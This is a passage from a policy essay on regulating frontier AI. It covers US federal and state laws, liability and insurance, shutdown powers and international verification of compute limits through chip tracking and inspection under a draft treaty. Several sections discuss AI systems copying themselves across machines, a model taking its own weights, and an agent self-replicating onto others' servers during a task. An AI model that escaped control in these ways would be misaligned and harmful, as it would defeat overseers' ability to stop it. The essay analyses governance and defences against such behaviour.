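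The White House has tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order, but the Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* calls that order fairly weak without Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Replacing weak state laws with a strong federal one might be worthwhile, but Congress could override the state laws without ever passing strong federal rules.

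### Promises or laws

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the Accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies have 93 days from signing the Accord to hire their auditors. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't fine a developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later. If the FRONTIER Act becomes law, its first yearly audits would come about a year later.

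Companies also know more about their models than legislators do, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. A law that named today's tests could force companies to keep running them long after they stopped being useful. California's approach mostly avoids this problem, as do laws that let a regulator update the technical details.

Competition with China is a fairly good argument against a slow licensing agency but a poor one against Illinois's audits. The argument is that if American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese developers don't, the frontier will move to China and American rules will protect nobody. A power to block releases could delay them by months, whereas METR's investigation at Anthropic took only a few people, a trivial expense for a company that spends billions on chips.

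The case for binding rules is that companies may abandon voluntary promises when they become hard to keep. Anthropic weakened its own policy in February 2026 because pausing alone would leave less careful developers to set the pace. That is an even better reason for a law that applies to everyone. The Accord can't solve this problem because it covers only the six companies that signed it, and Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models, did not.

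A law would also protect companies from the government. Under the current mix of promises and government pressure, a developer can lose its foreign customers as abruptly as Anthropic did in June. A statute could define what evidence the government needs, who decides and how a company can appeal.

The companies seem to expect some federal law. OpenAI published a blueprint for one on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each of its provisions. Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) say the draft lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Setting a threshold isn't outrageous in itself, and the FRONTIER Act also uses a figure of 50 people dead or seriously injured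 to define a catastrophic risk. The bigger problem is the limit to imminent risks, because the best time to act against a system that can copy itself is well before the danger is imminent.

At the signing, Governor Pritzker attributed the lack of a federal law to many in Washington who "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

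### Courts, insurers, customers and employees

Regulators can penalize a developer, and people harmed by its AI system can sue. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies.

The threat of damages works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could spend $50 million on a precaution that removes a one in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million, so the precaution is worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. This would be true even if courts always awarded full damages.

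Proving a case can be hard too. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. The rules compensate only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used them against OpenAI.

Compulsory insurance can partly fix the problem with very large harms. Khanna's plan would require companies to have extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. If the developer in the example had to insure itself for $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. If the insurer dropped that premium once the precaution was in place, the precaution would be worth buying. Insurers might also demand an outside audit before agreeing to cover a company.

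It is hard to find an insurer who can price a risk with no history. American nuclear operators have a similar problem. They buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress capped their liability at around that level, so the public bears any losses above it. A similar scheme for AI would at least put a price on some of the risk, but a cap set too low would subsidize the most dangerous models.

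Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. Before American agencies use a cloud service, an accredited outside assessor normally has to check its security. An agency could similarly refuse to buy an AI model without a recent audit, a tested shutdown procedure and a register of its running copies. This needs no new law and could happen within months.

Government contracts can influence only companies that want the business, and a government can also use them to get other things it wants. The Center for American Progress describes the government punishing Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems, a day before OpenAI signed its own. A developer that depends on one large customer may find it hard to refuse that customer's unwise requests.

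None of these measures works if nobody outside the company finds out what happened. California and Illinois protect some employees who report dangers, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers there must tell those employees about their rights and give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. The draft Great American AI Act would also ban retaliation, but would require neither the notice nor the anonymous channel. California's law protects staff who assess or manage safety risks when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to an outside auditor. Adding licensed auditors to that list would be a small change, and would help with disputes like the one that followed the dismissals at OpenAI.

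### Orders to stop and rules on copying

A few authorities can already stop a model, but each acts alone. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market. The US Commerce Department used export controls in June, but they are awkward for this purpose because the order depended on who was using the model. It would not obviously have applied to a dangerous model that only Americans used.

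The AI Kill Switch Act would fill this gap in the United States by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says developers of the most powerful systems would also have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This duty is the better of the two provisions, because anyone with the power to order a shutdown would depend on it.

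The Accord's board committee is the closest thing to a collective override in any of these instruments. It is a defined group that is supposed to be independent of management and will receive the auditor's reports, but it has no stated power to stop a model. A company could give it that power now, perhaps by letting any two members order a pause.

California's law could make such a rule binding without new legislation. If a developer's safety framework said who could stop a model and how many of them had to agree, the state could fine the developer for breaking that rule. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and explain why it made it.

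Even less law covers replication. The preamble to the AI Act mentions the risk of models making copies of themselves, but a preamble only helps courts interpret the rules and creates no duties. The EU's code calls for signatories to guard against a model taking its own weights, much as they would against a dishonest employee. This rule is useful for closed models but does nothing about open-weight ones.

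Ordinary criminal law covers some of the remaining cases. A person who tells an AI system to break into computers and install itself there can be prosecuted for hacking. But the main American law against computer intrusion requires the offender to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent copies itself onto a stranger's server while working on an ordinary task, there may be nobody to convict, because no person intended the break-in. A ban on unapproved copying could make the operator liable without proof of intent, just as a factory owner can be fined for an accidental chemical leak.

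## Could rival states verify one another's compliance?

A national law can bind developers in one country, but it doesn't apply to a dangerous model trained secretly elsewhere. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so any international limit depends mainly on them. Neither would trust the other to comply, so each would need a way to check.

Most proposals for verifying compliance start with chips because models are easy to hide. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself through a chain of machines in Palisade's test has about 54 gigabytes of weights, which fit on a memory stick. No inspector could prove that a country doesn't have such a file. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*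 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate memory production, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, and as it grows, counting chips at these few firms will miss more of them.

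### From the factory to the training run

Yonadav Shavit set out much of the basic scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights it was working on. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the code, the data and some intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner to match each one to a transcript. They would then re-run parts of the training to confirm that the transcript was genuine.

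Inspectors can probably detect a banned run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for the run. If inspectors check 50 chips at random, the probability that they miss all 1,000 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If the owner uses only 100 chips, that probability rises to about 60 percent. But the run then takes ten times as long, which gives inspectors time for ten such checks, and the probability that all ten miss it is less than 1 percent.

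Inspections work only if inspectors know about all the chips, so checks have to start at the factory. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to track each new AI chip from production through sale to installation. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until someone witnessed its destruction. For chips already in use, governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and intelligence.

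Each country would also declare its AI data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing each building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, which could reveal a hidden room full of chips. Cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Firms that supply other specialised parts for data centres could help expose a site that a government hadn't declared.

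Satellites can find large sites by their size and heat. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A cluster of 1,000 needs only 1.4 megawatts, which a factory could easily use for other work. Power readings can also help inspectors at declared sites, but Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warn that inspectors learn little from a whole data centre's power use if other power-hungry work runs in the same building.

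Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing just from knowing where they are. One clue is network traffic, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Inspectors could attach recording devices to the cables, or insist on slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Training is harder to distinguish from running a model when it uses reinforcement learning, because the model then spends much of its time producing answers to be scored.

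Devices inside the chips could record more, but rival states would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Scher and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that mechanisms able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Existing attestation isn't good enough for this, so inspectors would need physical access at first.

Each side would also fear that the other had built a spying tool into the monitoring devices. Inspecting a random sample would partly address this. One side brings 20 devices, and the other picks ten at random to take apart and lets the rest go into use. If two of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, engineers would find at least one of them 76 percent of the time, assuming they recognise a transmitter when they see it.

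Re-running a sample of the training is the most direct way to check a developer's declaration. But chips can round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest re-run may not match exactly. Inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of error, and a cheat might hide small changes within it. They also need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Proofs that verify the training without revealing either would be better, but Anthropic's FlashProve prototype covers running a model, not training one.

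### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The draft measures training runs by the number of calculations:

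- New training runs above 10^24 calculations are banned. This is less than some models already used in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24.
- For further training of existing models, the limit is 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a new run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, no approval is needed.

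Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. A developer with exactly 16 would need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24.

Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The table extends the paper's calculation to 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill, and adds the paper's assessment of how hard each size of cluster is to find.

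| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A government could therefore break the treaty's limit with a cluster that its rivals might never find. But it would struggle to match the largest training runs with a hidden cluster, which is probably more important.

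The limits would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After just over four years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take 10^22, which unregistered chips could do in a week.

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training over many sites. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching a few hundred people is feasible, but it would miss research done by AI agents. METR already attributes most of the recent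 acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so this part of the plan is weaker now than when it was drafted.

If one state suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Penalties could include extra monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and the treaty's other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

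A serious flaw in the procedure is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory and block an official finding that it had broken the rules. A state that believed its rival was cheating would then have to rely on its own intelligence, and the draft would still let it use force. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. But no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a good procedure may go unused.

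### What this would verify for each control

Hidden hardware makes an AAL-4 audit difficult, and chip registers that a rival state had checked would help auditors with this problem. But auditors couldn't tell from the registers whether a company's monitoring worked or whether its managers had ignored a warning. Under the draft, an international technical body could test models that developers trained within the limits, and might give governments only a summary of the results.

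A shared override is harder to verify. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop a dangerous family of models. Each country's inspectors could confirm that the chips at the other's declared sites were off, but they could not confirm that every copy of the weights had been deleted. Either side could restart the models from a hidden copy, so the stop would be credible only while the inspectors stayed.

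The order in which the two countries stop also matters, because the first to stop falls behind if the other doesn't follow. They could take turns switching off a tenth of their chips, with a check after each step, so that neither was ever more than a tenth ahead. This might suit a planned pause but would be far too slow in an emergency.

Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's AI clusters through built-in switches. Neither country would then have to trust the other to carry out a stop. But a government planning a war could begin by disabling its enemy's data centres, and criminals would have two sets of controls to attack. A less drastic version would use chips that stop without regular approval, as Nitzberg suggests, with several countries controlling the approvals. Either design would be easier to accept for data centres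 that train new models than for those that hospitals and banks rely on.

Counting chips helps least with verifying a limit on self-replication. A building could hold 16 copies of the small model from Palisade's test, each on its own chip, without having to register. Lowering the registration threshold to one chip would mean tracking millions of separate chips, and would still miss replicators on consumer devices.

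States have less reason to cheat on limits on self-replication. A government might hope to gain from a secret training run, but a system that copies itself without anyone's approval threatens that government's networks as well as its rival's. Prompt warnings and help with cleaning up infected machines would therefore be more useful than inspections. If a state deliberately released a self-replicating system as a weapon, however, the hard part would be proving who did it.

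### Nuclear and biological weapons

Like nuclear weapons, large training runs need scarce materials and conspicuous facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues note that it has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals in place. Its inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so they know how large a loss should concern them. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that the draft's limits are guesses.

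The IAEA's record also shows the danger of inspecting only declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at a complex they visited. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared activity in countries that accept the rules. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later, and has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

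Self-replicating models are more like germs, which a laboratory can grow from a tiny sample with ordinary equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. Its members rely mainly on voluntary declarations and a conference every five years. The Soviet Union helped draw up the convention, then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The West learned its scale mainly from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose government and company secrets.

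Governments could raise the same two objections to inspecting AI. The Soviet case also suggests that informers may be the best source on activity that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes could work even if a state split its AI development among small clusters. Scher and colleagues sensibly propose offering asylum to informers and their families, though a scientist in an authoritarian country would still take an enormous risk by informing.

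### Spying, cheating and power

An inspector who can look inside a data centre can also learn who uses it and how it works. The Soviet Union long resisted on-site inspections, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s had to rely on satellites and other remote methods. The paper suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where a visit could reveal much more than how the chips are used.

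Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could wait at the gates of certain factories and weigh the lorries coming out, but couldn't go inside. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor a data centre's power supply and network connections from outside. This would protect secrets well, but inspectors couldn't reliably distinguish a banned training run from a permitted one.

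The risk of spying also depends on which training runs the treaty allows. Under the draft, inspectors would see code and data only for runs well below the frontier, so they would learn less of value. If a treaty allowed frontier training under inspection, inspectors would see the secrets that companies and governments most want to keep.

Evading one detection method is easier than evading all of them. Suppose satellites, supplier records, power data and informers each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a determined government would try to defeat several at once, for example by building underground, generating its own power and keeping staff on site.

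A state might still think the reward for cheating justifies the risk. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence has no winner, so a cheat gains nothing. This would persuade only leaders who already share their view of the danger. A more practical reply is that verification can miss some breaches, as long as it catches a cheating state before that state gets far ahead. By that standard, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is worrying but probably tolerable for a year or two.

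A state that cheats openly is a bigger threat to the agreement than one that cheats secretly. If it expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in 12 days. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to remove or disable all its large AI clusters, but a country leaving in order to race would be unlikely to comply. Destroying the chips in advance would give the others much more time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end most of the useful work done with AI.

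The treaty would concentrate power, because two governments would set the limits for everyone and countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company. They also propose narrow legal powers and more openness to prevent abuse. Their comparison is a reasonable case for public control, but it doesn't justify giving all of that control to the United States and China. The Council could admit other countries, and the treaty would probably have to guarantee India or Brazil a share of the decisions to win their support.

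### Diplomacy in 2026

No government has publicly proposed anything close to this draft. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Either side could use such a channel to warn the other about an escaped system, but it gives neither a way to check the other's claims.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell from a missile strike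 whether an officer considered the decision or just pressed "approve".

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. American controls make verification harder because they give Chinese buyers a reason to hide chips they obtained illegally, and give China a reason to build factories that foreign inspectors don't watch. An honest Chinese declaration might expose smugglers, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips already in the country.

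Other governments have called for more. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was on the published list. The list did include the Netherlands, whose support matters more than its size suggests because ASML is Dutch.

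At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The United States and China can each veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

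Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to come in stages, with a communication channel in one of the early stages. At that stage, the United States and China would also privately exchange lists of their data centres each year and notify each other before very large training runs. They could do this without admitting inspectors, and each could compare the other's list with its own satellite images.
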